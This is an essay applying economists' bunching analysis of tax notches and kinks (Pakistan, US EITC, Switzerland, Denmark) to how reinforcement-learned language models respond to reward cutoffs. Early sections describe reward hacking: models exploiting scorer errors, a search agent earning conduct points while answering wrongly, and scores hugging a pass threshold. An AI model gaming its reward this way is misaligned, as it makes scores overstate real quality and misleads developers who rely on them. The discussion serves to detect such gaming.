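# Bunching at tax notches as a model of how reinforcement-learned policies respond to reward cutoffs

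## Thresholds, rewards and score distributions

Bunching is the crowding of observations on the favourable side of a cutoff in a payoff schedule. Economists have studied it mostly in income tax. In Pakistan between 2006 and 2008, a self-employed man paid a single tax rate on all his taxable income, and that rate was 2.5 percentage points higher if his income was just over 300,000 rupees than if it was exactly 300,000. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found a sharp cluster of tax returns at or just below this limit and a drop just above it. A similar pattern could arise in a language model if a developer has a second model mark its answers out of ten and trains it with a reward for every answer that scores 7.0 or more. After training, the typical answer might score 7.1, just above the cutoff.

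A taxpayer can read the tax rule and decide how to respond, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever earned reward. But in both cases observations bunch beside a cutoff, and since 2010 economists have developed methods for using such bunching to infer the behaviour that produced it.

### Kinks and notches

A payoff schedule can break at a cutoff in two ways. At a kink its slope changes; at a notch its level jumps. For a person with income z, a tax rate t, a cutoff K and a rise of Δ in the rate, the two schedules look like this:

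| Income | Take-home pay with a kink at K | Take-home pay with a notch at K |
|---|---|---|
| z ≤ K | (1 − t)z | (1 − t)z |
| z > K | (1 − t)z − Δ(z − K) | (1 − t)z − Δz |

If the cutoff K is 300,000 rupees and the rate increase Δ is 0.025, the first rupee past a kink costs an extra 0.025 rupees in tax. The first rupee past a notch costs about 7,500, because the higher rate applies to the whole income. Taxpayers also respond differently to the two. In 2008 a reform let Pakistani wage earners choose between the old notched schedule and a kinked one, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other income levels. Kleven and Waseem report that the bunching at the old notches disappeared and that the new kinks produced at most a small amount, which was not statistically significant.

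A tax notch raises the tax bill above an income cutoff, so people bring their income down to the cutoff. A reward for scoring at least 7.0 works in the opposite direction, because the favourable side is above the cutoff and scores have to rise to reach it. This difference affects the algebra. Kleven and Waseem warn that their formula for the strength of the response holds only when the tax bill rises at the cutoff, and that a fall in the bill needs a separate derivation.

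### What a histogram can and cannot show

The running variable is the measured quantity, such as an income, an exam mark or a model's score, that determines which side of the cutoff an observation falls on. Its density describes how concentrated observations are around each value, and a histogram with narrow bins approximates it. The Pakistani study used bins 100 rupees wide.

Bunching means that more observations lie close to a cutoff on its favourable side than in the counterfactual distribution, the one that would exist without the cutoff. The surplus is called the excess mass, and the deficit on the unfavourable side is called the missing mass. A heap in the histogram is not enough to show a response to the cutoff. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed in Pakistan reported an income that was a multiple of 1,000, so some of them would have reported exactly 300,000, an especially round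 number, even under a flat tax.

Economists cannot observe the counterfactual distribution of incomes, so they estimate it. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to leave out the bins around the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend the curve across the gap. The estimate relies on the assumption that people far from the cutoff ignored it.

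### How economists came to study bunching

The early work on notches was about policy design. In *Notches*, a 1984 working paper published in a journal the following year, Blinder and Rosen noted that economists had "an instinctively negative reaction" to such schemes and asked whether the reaction was fair. Their main example was a subsidy for charitable giving, in which the government pays a fixed grant to anyone who gives at least a set amount. Some people give too little for the grant to tempt them, and others already give more than the minimum and receive the grant anyway. The people in between bunch at the minimum by raising their gifts to exactly that amount.

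Blinder and Rosen simulated 499 people with different tastes for giving. An ordinary subsidy of 20 percent on every unit given raised total donations from 24.3 to 30.5 units and cost the treasury 6.1. A grant worth 1.5 percent of income, paid only to people who gave at least 11.6 percent of their income, achieved the same total at a cost of 2.6, though with roughly twice the economic distortion. If the minimum was instead 3 percent of income, the grant needed to reach that total cost 81.9.

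A quarter of a century later, Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used this crowding to estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which reported income changes when the share a person keeps of each extra dollar changes by one percent. In standard models, as Saez had set out in a 1999 version of the work, the amount of bunching at a kink is proportional to this elasticity, so he could estimate it from the number of surplus tax returns there. He looked for bunching at the kinks of the US income tax and found it clearly at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for working people on low incomes. It appeared only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it.

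Kleven and Waseem's *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013) extended the method to notches, using about a million Pakistani tax returns a year. A notch creates both excess mass and missing mass, and measuring the missing mass helps separate people who don't want to respond from those held back by an optimization friction. An optimization friction is anything that keeps an agent from its best choice, such as inattention or the difficulty of changing jobs.

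When Kleven reviewed the method in *Bunching* (2016), researchers had already applied it to social insurance, education, regulation and private-sector pricing. Marx later counted 73 bunching papers in leading journals, more than half of them about notches. Part of the method's appeal is that it needs little data. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that anonymous counts of tax returns at each income level are enough, and list educational test scores among the later uses. A developer who has kept the scores of a model's answers already has equivalent data.

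### Policies, rewards and gates

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and draws from them, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Scoring a large sample of a policy's answers produces a distribution of scores, much like the distribution of incomes in a population of taxpayers.

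In reinforcement learning, the training program samples answers from the policy, a scorer grades them, a rule converts the scores into rewards, and an update makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. One common method compares the rewards of answers to the same question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses this method with eight answers per question.

The rule that turns marks into rewards need not contain a cutoff. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) a judge model gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 5, and the reward is that number minus one, divided by four. Every extra point is worth 0.25, wherever on the scale it falls. A step reward works differently. It pays a fixed amount R when the score s reaches a cutoff τ, and nothing otherwise:

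r(s) = 0 if s < τ, and r(s) = R if s ≥ τ.

A threshold reward is also called a hard gate. If the threshold τ is 7.0, an answer that scores 6.9 earns nothing, while answers that score 7.1 and 9.4 earn the same reward.

Most training of this kind starts from a model that already writes competent text, called the reference policy, and developers often want the trained policy to stay close to it. They can encourage this by subtracting a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. If π is the trained policy and π₀ the reference policy, the KL divergence for a given prompt is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π puts high probability on answers that were very unlikely under π₀. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β.

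*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 in one of its comparisons. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's answers (by probability) and doubles the probability of each of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69, from the reference policy. The resulting penalty is about 0.07, which is small compared with a reward of 1 for each passing answer.

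A policy shows threshold hugging when its passing scores lie closer to the cutoff than the reference policy's passing scores do. In the opening example, the trained model hugs the threshold if its passing answers average 7.2 and the untrained model's averaged 8.0. A higher pass rate alone would not count as hugging, and a step reward does not by definition produce it. The baseline is easier to measure here than in economics, because a developer who has kept the reference policy can draw as many answers from it as needed, whereas economists cannot observe Pakistan without its tax brackets.

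Practitioners currently use gates to stop a model from collecting minor points while it fails at the main task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, a language model that looks things up before it answers. One version of its reward added points for a correct answer and for relying on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for faults such as repeated searches, so the agent could score well on conduct even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, exact matches on questions held back from training fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent, while the training score rose to about 0.50.

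Verma then multiplied the conduct points by a factor that rises smoothly from zero for a wrong answer to 0.73 for a fully correct one, so the schedule has no notch. He reports that the exploitation stopped, though this is one practitioner's account of his own runs. He preferred a smooth factor partly because an almost-correct answer still earns something, which is a good reason. He also wanted to keep the reward differentiable, which is a weaker reason because this kind of training does not need to differentiate the reward.

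*StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images as well as text, has a sharp reward cutoff at a correct final answer. It gives 0.10 for correct format and 0.25 for a correct final answer. Only responses with a correct final answer can receive up to 0.75 more for working that matches a reference solution, plus a small bonus for consistency. A right answer with every component at its full value of 1 scores about 1.21, while the same quality of working towards a wrong answer scores 0.10.

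Correctness in that scheme is binary, however, so no answer can be just barely correct. A bunching analysis needs a graded running variable. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) has one in answer length, because its format gate withholds every other reward from an answer that is too short. One could plot a histogram of answer lengths and look for a cluster just past the minimum.

### What a pass rate leaves out

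The pass rate, the share of answers that reach the cutoff, cannot show whether a policy trained on a step reward became good or only good enough for the scorer. The distribution of scores is more informative. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and two policies both pass 90 percent of the time, but the first policy's passing scores are spread between 7 and 10, while the second's all fall between 7.0 and 7.2. If the scorer is a quarter of a point too generous, all of the second policy's passes should have been failures, but probably only a few of the first's.

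Scorers make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, observes that most measures used in training are proxies for what people care about, and defines reward hacking as strategies that score highly without being the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained against checklists of things an answer should contain. The final model did better than its starting point on completeness but worse on every other dimension, including overall quality. A histogram of checklist scores would not have revealed this decline. The distribution of scores from the training scorer, which determines the reward, can show that scores sit suspiciously close to a cutoff. Judging whether the answers are good requires an independent scorer, a better judge that the developer uses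 only to check quality.

In economics, bunching designs have two aims, according to the lecture slides *PhD course bunching*. The first is to provide evidence that people respond at all, and the second is to map the response onto a parameter that predicts the effect of a policy change. The slides describe the second as "not easy".

A break in the density at a cutoff may indicate a response to it. Statisticians developed formal tests for such breaks to check for manipulation of the running variable in studies that compare cases on either side of a threshold. In a large sample, a sharp break at 7.0 that is absent under the reference policy would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it could still have causes other than the reward.

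The size of the break is much harder to interpret, even when the subjects are people. Kleven and Waseem note that, at a kink, strongly responsive taxpayers with large frictions can produce the same heap as weakly responsive taxpayers with none. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that the heap alone does not reveal the elasticity unless one restricts how tastes vary across the population. Marx takes this objection to apply to kinks rather than notches. Bunching estimators also assume that people react to the true marginal tax rate, an assumption that Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) examine with administrative tax data in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*. A trained policy may not even have a stable number like an elasticity to recover. The size of its heap may depend on R, β, how long training ran,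 and how many answers near the cutoff the reference policy gave.

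## How a tax notch moves people to a cutoff

The number of people who bunch at a notch depends on how much each of them will change their income to reach it. Kleven and Waseem derive this in a model without frictions, where everyone knows the tax schedule and can earn any income they choose if they put in the effort. The Pakistani returns show that real taxpayers fall well short of these assumptions, but the model specifies exactly who moves and from how far away.

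Suppose people who earn up to a cutoff K of 400,000 rupees pay 10 percent of their income in tax, and people who earn more pay 12.5 percent of all their income. The tax bill then jumps from 40,000 to 50,000 rupees at the cutoff. This schedule is invented, but its rate increase of 2.5 percentage points is at the upper end of the usual range in Pakistan.

### Choosing an income under a flat tax

In the model, each person chooses the income z that maximises

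u = z − T(z) − [n / (1 + 1/e)] · (z/n)^(1 + 1/e).

The first two terms are take-home pay, which is income minus the tax bill T(z). The third is the effort needed to earn z, valued in rupees. Each extra rupee of income takes more effort than the one before. The number n measures ability, and people with a higher n need less effort to earn the same income. The number e is the elasticity.

Economists call this utility function quasi-linear because it is linear in take-home pay but not in effort. In the model, then, losing a fixed sum of money doesn't make anyone work harder to replace it, which keeps the algebra simple. The model also assumes a constant elasticity, which Kleven and Waseem say they could easily relax.

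Under a flat tax at rate t, a person keeps 1 − t of each extra rupee. It pays to earn more until the effort cost of the next rupee, which is (z/n)^(1/e), equals the amount kept. Solving for income gives

z = n(1 − t)^e.

With no tax, z equals n, so ability in this model is the income a person would earn untaxed. If the tax rate is 10 percent and e is 0.2, everyone earns about 98 percent of n. Raising the flat rate to 12.5 percent would reduce the share of income that people keep by 2.8 percent but their incomes by only 0.56 percent, so an elasticity of 0.2 describes people who respond rather weakly to ordinary tax changes.

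In the model, ability varies smoothly across the population, and under a flat tax everyone's income is the same multiple of their ability, so the counterfactual distribution of incomes is smooth too. Any spike or gap after the tax change must come from the notch.

### The dominated region and the marginal buncher

Someone who earns 405,000 rupees under the notched schedule takes home 354,375. If they earned 5,000 less, they would take home 360,000, which is 5,625 more for less work, so nobody who values both money and free time would stay at 405,000.

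The same is true of every income just above the cutoff until take-home pay has climbed back to 360,000. This happens at 411,429 rupees. The stretch in between is the dominated region, and its width is

ΔK / (1 − t − Δ) = 10,000 / 0.875 = 11,429,

where Δ is the rise in the tax rate. The numerator is the jump in the tax bill, and the denominator is the share of each further rupee that the person keeps. Neither depends on the elasticity or on how people weigh money against effort.

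Above the dominated region, moving down to the cutoff means giving up some take-home pay in exchange for less work. People who would have earned only slightly more than 411,429 will make the trade, because they give up little money and save a good deal of effort. The trade becomes less attractive as income rises. The marginal buncher is the person who gains exactly as much from moving to the cutoff as from staying above it. With an elasticity of 0.2, the marginal buncher would have earned about 451,200 rupees under the flat tax and now has two equally good options:

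| Rupees | At the cutoff | At the best income above it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 400,000 | 448,646 |
| Take-home pay | 360,000 | 392,565 |
| Cost of effort | 32,862 | 65,427 |
| Take-home pay minus effort | 327,138 | 327,138 |

Kleven and Waseem find this person by setting the two utilities equal. Let x be the cutoff divided by the income that the marginal buncher would have earned under the flat tax. For a rise in the rate on all income, their condition becomes

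x − x^(1 + 1/e) / (1 + 1/e) = [1 − Δ/(1 − t)]^(1 + e) / (1 + e).

Both sides are in units of the marginal buncher's take-home pay under the flat tax. The left side is utility at the cutoff, which is take-home pay there, x, minus the cost of the effort needed to earn K. The right side is utility at the best income above the cutoff. The ratio Δ/(1 − t) is the proportional fall in the share of income a person keeps, here 2.8 percent. Raising the bracket to the power 1 + e accounts for the higher tax on each rupee and the slight reduction in income that the higher rate causes. Dividing by 1 + e subtracts the cost of effort, which at a freely chosen income is always e/(1 + e) of take-home pay, or one sixth when e is 0.2.

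With the example's numbers, the condition reduces to x − x⁶/6 = 0.8056. The solution is x = 0.8866, which puts the marginal buncher's flat-tax income 12.8 percent, or about 51,200 rupees, above the cutoff.

### The spike and the hole

The notch divides people into three groups. Those who would have earned 400,000 or less earn the same as before, because their tax hasn't changed. Those who would have earned between 400,000 and 451,200 move to exactly 400,000. Those who would have earned more than 451,200 stay above the cutoff but work a little less, because they now keep 87.5 rather than 90 percent of each rupee. For example, a person who would have earned 500,000 earns about 497,200.

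The income distribution therefore has a spike at the cutoff and a hole from just above it to about 448,600 rupees. If the flat tax would have put 50 people in every 100-rupee bin, the spike would hold about 25,600 extra people.

So far everyone has had the same elasticity. If elasticities differ, the far edge of the hole blurs. A person who would have earned 430,000 moves to the cutoff if e is 0.2 but stays above it if e is 0.05. The dominated region remains empty whatever the mix of elasticities, and beyond it the density rises gradually until it meets the level it would have had without the notch. (The higher rate also shifts incomes far above the cutoff slightly, which Kleven and Waseem ignore in this part of the argument because the shift is small.)

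A notch can also lead people to stop working altogether. Kleven and Waseem allow for this by adding a fixed cost of having a job to their model. Hardly anyone who would have earned just above the cutoff quits, because dropping back to the cutoff leaves them almost as well off as before. Dropping back is a worse option for people who would have earned more, so some of those who were already close to giving up work quit. Their leaving lowers the density above the cutoff without adding to the spike. Kleven and Waseem consider this effect negligible for the Pakistani notches, which are modest and affect people with high incomes by local standards.

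### Large responses from small elasticities

A kink with the same change in the rate has a far smaller effect. Suppose the 12.5 percent rate applied only to the part of income above 400,000. In the model this is equivalent to the notch combined with a refund of 10,000 rupees to everyone above the cutoff, which removes the jump and leaves only the change in slope. People now move to the cutoff if they would have earned up to

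K · [(1 − t) / (1 − t − Δ)]^e

under the flat tax. With e at 0.2 this is 402,260, only 0.57 percent above the cutoff. With 50 people in each bin, about 1,130 would bunch, compared with 25,600 at the notch.

For the same tax change and a range of elasticities, the next table shows how far above the cutoff the marginal buncher's income would be under a flat tax.

| Elasticity e | Notch (rupees) | Kink (rupees) |
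|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,400 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 27,000 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 36,700 | 1,130 |
| 0.2 | 51,200 | 2,260 |
| 0.5 | 82,500 | 5,670 |

At the kink, the distance is almost exactly proportional to the elasticity, so reducing e from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the distance to a quarter. At the notch, the same reduction leaves more than half of the distance. This is because people at their best income lose very little by moving a short way from it, since the last few rupees they earned were barely worth the effort. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. Moving to the cutoff avoids a 10,000-rupee jump in tax, which makes a long move worthwhile even when the elasticity is low.

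As income rises from the cutoff to 451,200 rupees, the tax bill rises from 40,000 to about 56,400. Someone choosing between these two incomes therefore faces an implicit tax rate of 32 percent on the extra income, although the official rates are only 10 and 12.5 percent. If the choice is between the cutoff and the top of the dominated region, the implicit rate is 100 percent.

Heavy bunching at a notch is therefore weak evidence that people are sensitive to tax rates. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, a study of Pakistan, concludes that notches are inefficient because they cause large changes in behaviour even among people whose elasticities are small.

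The first row of the table shows the limit as the elasticity approaches zero, where people earn exactly n whatever the tax rate, and earning less than n saves them almost no effort. Nobody moves at a kink, because every extra rupee still adds to take-home pay, but people in the dominated region of a notch still move, because they would have more money at the cutoff. So some people would bunch at a notch that raises the tax bill even if nobody responded to the marginal tax rate. If nobody bunched there, that would suggest that people could not adjust their incomes or did not know about the notch.

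Cutoffs can also affect each other. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) extends the model to schedules with several kinks and notches. It shows that a notch can change which people bunch at a kink further up the schedule, but a second kink does not change which people bunch at the first kink below it. In the example, a small extra rise in the marginal rate at 420,000 rupees would produce no heap, because the notch has already moved people out of that part of the distribution.

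### Kinks in the US Earned Income Tax Credit

The model's prediction that kinks produce little bunching broadly agrees with what Saez found in American tax returns. The Earned Income Tax Credit grows with a worker's earnings up to a first kink, stays level for a while, and then shrinks. Because extra earnings stop raising the credit at the first kink, people who can control the income they report have a reason to bunch there.

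Saez found bunching by self-employed people at this first kink, and some bunching at the income where people start to owe federal income tax. He found none at any other kink in the schedule, including the later kinks of the credit and the boundaries between the higher tax brackets.

People at those kinks may have had an elasticity above zero even though they did not bunch. In the invented example, replacing the flat tax with a kinked one gives people just above the cutoff very little reason to adjust. Even someone well above it, who would ideally earn 2,000 or 3,000 rupees less, gains only about 28 rupees a year by adjusting, which the slightest inconvenience would outweigh. Under the notch, by contrast, someone who stays at 405,000 rupees loses 5,625 rupees in take-home pay.

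*EITC and the Self-employed* (Kuka, 2014) gives two possible explanations for the contrast between the self-employed and employees. Self-employed people can vary their hours more easily, and they have more opportunity to misreport their income. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its effort cost could equally represent the trouble and risk of hiding income. A heap by itself shows only that reported income responds to the schedule, not whether anyone worked more or less.

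The elasticity determines how wide a range people move from to reach a kink, but the size of the heap there also depends on how many people would have been in that range. Even clear bunching therefore doesn't reveal the elasticity on its own. Saez's method in effect assumes that the density follows a straight line across the range. Bertanha and colleagues applied this method to US tax returns and got an elasticity of 0.43. When they assumed only that the density does not change too steeply, the data were compatible with an elasticity as low as 0.34. For married self-employed people, a method that also used personal characteristics gave 0.72, compared with 1.10 under the straight-line assumption.

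These differences matter in practice. According to Bertanha and colleagues, a standard formula for the best top tax rate gives a rate 13 percentage points higher when the elasticity is 0.34 than when it is 0.43.

### When crossing the cutoff brings a gain

At some notches, crossing the cutoff leaves people better off. Suppose everyone pays a flat tax of 10 percent and the government gives a bonus of 10,000 rupees to anyone who earns at least 400,000. The people who bunch are now those who would otherwise earn less than the cutoff, and they have to work more to reach it.

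The marginal buncher is again indifferent between two options, but the alternative to the cutoff now lies below it. Let y be the cutoff divided by the marginal buncher's flat-tax income, and let g be the bonus as a share of take-home pay at the cutoff, here 10,000/360,000. The condition is

y(1 + g) − y^(1 + 1/e) / (1 + 1/e) = 1 / (1 + e).

The left side is the utility of working up to the cutoff and collecting the bonus, and the right side is the utility of keeping the same income. The solution must have y greater than 1, because the marginal buncher starts below the cutoff. With e at 0.2, people below the cutoff raise their incomes to it if they would otherwise have earned at least 362,500 rupees, so the bonus moves people from as far as about 37,500 rupees below. A charge of 10,000 rupees on everyone above the cutoff, with no change in the tax rate, would move people from as far as about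 47,900 rupees above. The charge moves people farther because each additional rupee of income takes more effort to earn than the last, which makes a large increase in income especially hard.

At lower elasticities both distances shrink, but the bonus's distance shrinks proportionally more. It falls from 78 percent of the charge's distance when e is 0.2 to 68 percent when e is 0.05, where the bonus draws people from up to 17,600 rupees below the cutoff and the charge from up to 26,000 above. At zero elasticity, the charge still draws people from up to 11,100 rupees above, but the bonus draws nobody because no bonus of this size can induce people to earn more than their fixed capacity.

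There is also no dominated region below a bonus cutoff. A person who earns 399,000 rupees could take home 10,900 more by earning another 1,000, and most people would, but someone who found the extra work hard enough could sensibly refuse. A person in the dominated region above a tax notch could have both more money and more free time by earning less. Economists can therefore attribute observations in a dominated region to frictions without knowing anything about people's preferences, but they cannot do the same for observations just below a bonus cutoff.

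In Switzerland, crossing the same income cutoff raises the tax rate for some people and lowers it for others. Foreign employees on temporary permits who earn less than 120,000 francs a year pay a special tax rate that is uniform within each canton. Those who earn more pay the ordinary rate of their municipality, which may be higher or lower. In the canton of Zurich in 2010, the special rate for a single person near the cutoff was 11.62 percent, and ordinary rates ranged from about 10 to 13 percent. *Behavioral Responses to Local Tax Rates* (Schmidheiny and Slotwinski, 2015) derives a dominated region for the high-tax municipalities only. At an ordinary rate of 13 percent, it would be about 1,900 francs wide.

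As predicted, foreigners in high-tax municipalities lowered their incomes to just below the cutoff, and those in low-tax municipalities raised theirs to just above it. Schmidheiny and Slotwinski found that the upward adjustment was more pronounced, although the model predicts that a loss at the cutoff moves people from farther away than an equal gain does. This comparison is not a clean test of the model, because the tax differences may not be equally large in the two kinds of municipality. They also found large differences between groups of workers, which they attribute to bargaining power and to learning about the tax system from other people. The model includes neither, because it assumes that everyone knows the rules and sets their own income.

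A Danish tax scheme shows that people bunched above a favourable cutoff need not have come from below it. Since 1991, highly paid foreigners arriving in Denmark have been able to pay a flat tax of about 30 percent for up to three years, instead of an average rate of around 55 percent. They qualify only if their salary reaches a threshold, which was about 103,000 euros in 2009. The lower rate applies to the whole salary, so reaching the threshold saves them roughly a quarter of their salary in tax.

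The standard model predicts that workers just below the threshold will earn more to qualify. Most would stop exactly at the threshold, but those who started closest to it would go somewhat beyond, because the scheme also lets them keep more of each additional euro. The Pakistani-style example has a flat bonus without this second effect, so everyone who moves stops at the cutoff. In both cases, the number of extra people at or above the threshold should equal the number missing below it.

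Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, found bunching above the threshold but no matching shortage of earners below it. They conclude that the bunchers would have earned more without the scheme. They explain this by bargaining between workers and employers. When the tax falls, a worker will accept a lower salary before tax, and the employer keeps part of the saving. But the worker loses the tax break if the salary drops below the threshold, so some salaries that would have been higher end up just above it.

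Evidence from individual salaries supports this account. Kleven and colleagues estimate that the scheme lowered the pre-tax earnings of eligible migrants by 5 to 10 percent relative to other migrants. Among those who stayed in Denmark, earnings rose sharply when their three years in the scheme ended, whereas the standard model predicts a fall. Someone who saw only the heap above the threshold would have inferred that the tax break made people earn more.

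## Estimating the response from a histogram

The model in the previous section predicts a histogram from an elasticity. An economist working from tax returns has to do the reverse and infer the elasticity from the spike and the thinned stretch above it. Kleven and Waseem do this with a procedure that earlier researchers had used at kinks, which they extend to notches.

### From bins to an elasticity

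The procedure has seven steps.

1. Sort taxpayers into narrow income bins and count the people in each.
2. Mark out a window around the cutoff that takes in both the spike and the stretch that people left.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve across the window. Its height there is the estimated counterfactual.
5. Add up the differences between actual and predicted counts. The bins up to and including the cutoff give the excess mass B, and the bins above it give the missing mass.
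6. Convert B into a change in income, and the change in income into an elasticity.
7. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to get standard errors.

A single regression carries out steps 3 and 4. If c_j is the number of people in bin j and z_j is the income level of that bin, the regression is

c_j = p₀ + p₁z_j + p₂z_j² + … + p_q z_j^q + w_j + error.

The terms in z_j form a polynomial of order q, and Kleven and Waseem use order nine. The term w_j is a separate constant for each bin inside the window and zero elsewhere. These constants fit the window's bins perfectly, so the counts there don't affect the polynomial. The counterfactual is the prediction without these constants.

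Step 6 uses the fact that the spike contains the people who would otherwise have filled the stretch above the cutoff. If everyone within a distance Δz moves, then

B ≈ h₀ · Δz,

where h₀ is the counterfactual density at the cutoff. In the invented example of the last section, the spike held about 25,600 extra people and the counterfactual had 50 people per 100-rupee bin, or half a person per rupee. Dividing one by the other gives 51,200 rupees, which is how far the marginal buncher moved. Putting that distance into the marginal buncher's indifference condition and solving for e returns the elasticity of 0.2.

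If elasticities differ across people, the same division gives their average response. The elasticity calculated from that average only approximates the average elasticity, because the condition relating response to elasticity is not linear.

Kleven and Waseem also offer a cruder calculation that needs no utility function. It treats the notch as a kink that raises the marginal tax rate to the implicit rate between the cutoff and the marginal buncher's original income. In the invented example, this rate is 32 percent, and the calculation gives an elasticity of about 0.5 instead of 0.2. In their model, this method always overestimates the elasticity, because people would respond less to such a kink than to the notch. In the Pakistani data, the two methods gave fairly similar estimates.

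The analyst has to choose the window and the order of the polynomial. Kleven and Waseem chose values that made the counterfactual look credible, and then tried others. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), a preprint on public procurement in Colombia, illustrates how much these choices can matter. Colombian public bodies may use a quick procedure for purchases up to a legal threshold, which gives officials a reason to keep the estimated value of a purchase below it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño chose the order by cross-validation, leaving out one bin at a time and checking how well the curve predicted it. They found an excess of 49,631 purchases just below the threshold. Across 80 combinations of polynomial order and window, the excess ranged from 42,447 to 58,917.

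Many papers instead report the excess mass divided by the average counterfactual bin. In the Colombian data, this ratio ranged from 14.4 to 54.3 over the same 80 combinations. The counterfactual bins near the cutoff are small, so a slight bend in the curve greatly changes the denominator. Step 6 also divides by the counterfactual density, so any estimate of Δz is also sensitive to such bends.

To estimate standard errors, Kleven and Waseem draw at random from the regression's errors, add the draws to the fitted counts, and repeat the estimation on each new set of counts. The standard error is the standard deviation of the resulting estimates. This technique, the bootstrap, captures only the chance variation that the analyst resamples. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a standard error of 2,076 for their excess when they resampled individual public bodies, and 10,052 when they resampled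 whole groups of bodies that shared a threshold in a given year. Neither figure includes any error from the polynomial having the wrong shape inside the window.

### Round numbers

An estimator that ignored rounding would count every habitual rounder at 300,000 rupees as someone avoiding tax.

Many taxpayers in Pakistan report round incomes. Multiples of 1,000 are popular, and multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 are more so. Some people also round their monthly income. An annual income of 240,000 is 20,000 a month, so it is round by both measures, while 230,000 is round only as an annual figure. Kleven and Waseem add a constant to the regression for each degree of roundness in annual and monthly income, and let it vary across the income range because poorer taxpayers round more. They keep these constants in the counterfactual, so it also has spikes at round incomes. They attribute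 to a notch only the bunching that exceeds the spike at similarly round incomes without a notch, such as 250,000.

Correcting for bunching at round numbers requires similarly round incomes that are not notches. At the bottom of the Pakistani schedule, all the roundest numbers were notches, so Kleven and Waseem left that range out of their full-sample estimates.

They also ran the analysis without anyone who reported an exact multiple of 1,000, which removes the problem but also excludes more than half the self-employed. People who rounded bunched slightly less at the notches than those who did not, and more of them stayed in the dominated regions. After the correction for frictions described below, the two groups responded about equally. Rounding hardly mattered for wage earners, because only about 8 percent of them reported a multiple of 1,000.

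### Correcting for people who did not move

Frictions reduce the spike, so an estimator that leaves them out will understate the elasticity. At a notch, the dominated region shows how strong the frictions are, because only frictions can keep people there. The share of people who did not respond, α, is the average count in the dominated region divided by the average counterfactual count there.

If the same share is stuck everywhere within reach of the cutoff, the spike contains only the remaining 1 − α:

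B ≈ h₀ · (1 − α) · Δz.

The economist therefore divides the observed bunching by 1 − α.

The correction can more than quadruple the estimated elasticity. Suppose half the people in the invented example cannot adjust. The spike then holds 12,800 extra people instead of 25,600, and the uncorrected formula gives a response of 25,600 rupees, which the table in the last section converts to an elasticity just under 0.05. But the dominated region now holds 25 people per bin where the counterfactual has 50, so α is one half. Dividing by 1 − α recovers the true response of 51,200 rupees and the true elasticity of 0.2.

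The corrected figure is still likely to be too low, because people farther from the cutoff have less to gain by moving. In the example, moving to the cutoff is worth about 8,500 rupees, counting the effort saved, to someone who would have earned 420,000. It is worth 3,700 to someone who would have earned 440,000 and about 400 at 450,000. An adjustment cost of 4,000 rupees would stop the last two but not the first. The share stuck in the dominated region, where the gains are largest, therefore understates the share stuck higher up. The correction would be exact if adjusting were either free or impossible for each person.

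The point above the cutoff where the observed counts rejoin the counterfactual gives an upper bound on the elasticity. Between the cutoff and that point, some people are missing, and others remain either because of frictions or because their elasticity is too low to make moving worthwhile. Kleven and Waseem derive this bound by assuming that frictions explain everyone who remains. Under that assumption, everyone has the same elasticity, and the point of convergence shows how far the marginal buncher moved. If elasticities vary, the point reflects the most responsive people, so the bound overstates the average elasticity.

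The upper bound is also harder to estimate because it doesn't use the spike, the clearest feature of the data, and depends on a curve extended over a wide range of incomes. Kleven and Waseem place the convergence at the first income after which the two distributions stay within 5 percent of each other for 5,000 rupees.

### What the Pakistani returns showed

Pakistan taxed the self-employed and wage earners under separate schedules. Rates rose from 0 to 25 percent over thirteen notches for the self-employed, and from 0 to 20 percent over twenty notches for wage earners. Kleven and Waseem used every personal return filed for the tax years 2006 to 2008. They left out the three lowest notches for the self-employed, which were so close together that a person could jump more than one at a time. For wage earners, they used a group of notches in the middle of the schedule.

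Bunching grew with the size of the notch. Among the self-employed, the spike at 300,000 rupees, where the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, was larger than the one at 200,000, where it rose by one point. Yet no notch for the self-employed had a visible hole above it. The 2012 draft of the study gives these estimates:

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Share in dominated regions who did not move | 50–80% | about 90% |
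| Bunching without frictions, relative to observed bunching | 2–5 times | about 10 times |
| Change in income without frictions | mostly 5–15% | 2–5% |
| Elasticity, lower bound | mostly 0.05–0.20 | about 0.05 or less |
| Elasticity, upper bound | mostly 0.10–0.30 | not reported |

The abstract of the 2013 published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, also reports that most taxpayers in dominated ranges did not respond and that the underlying elasticity was modest.

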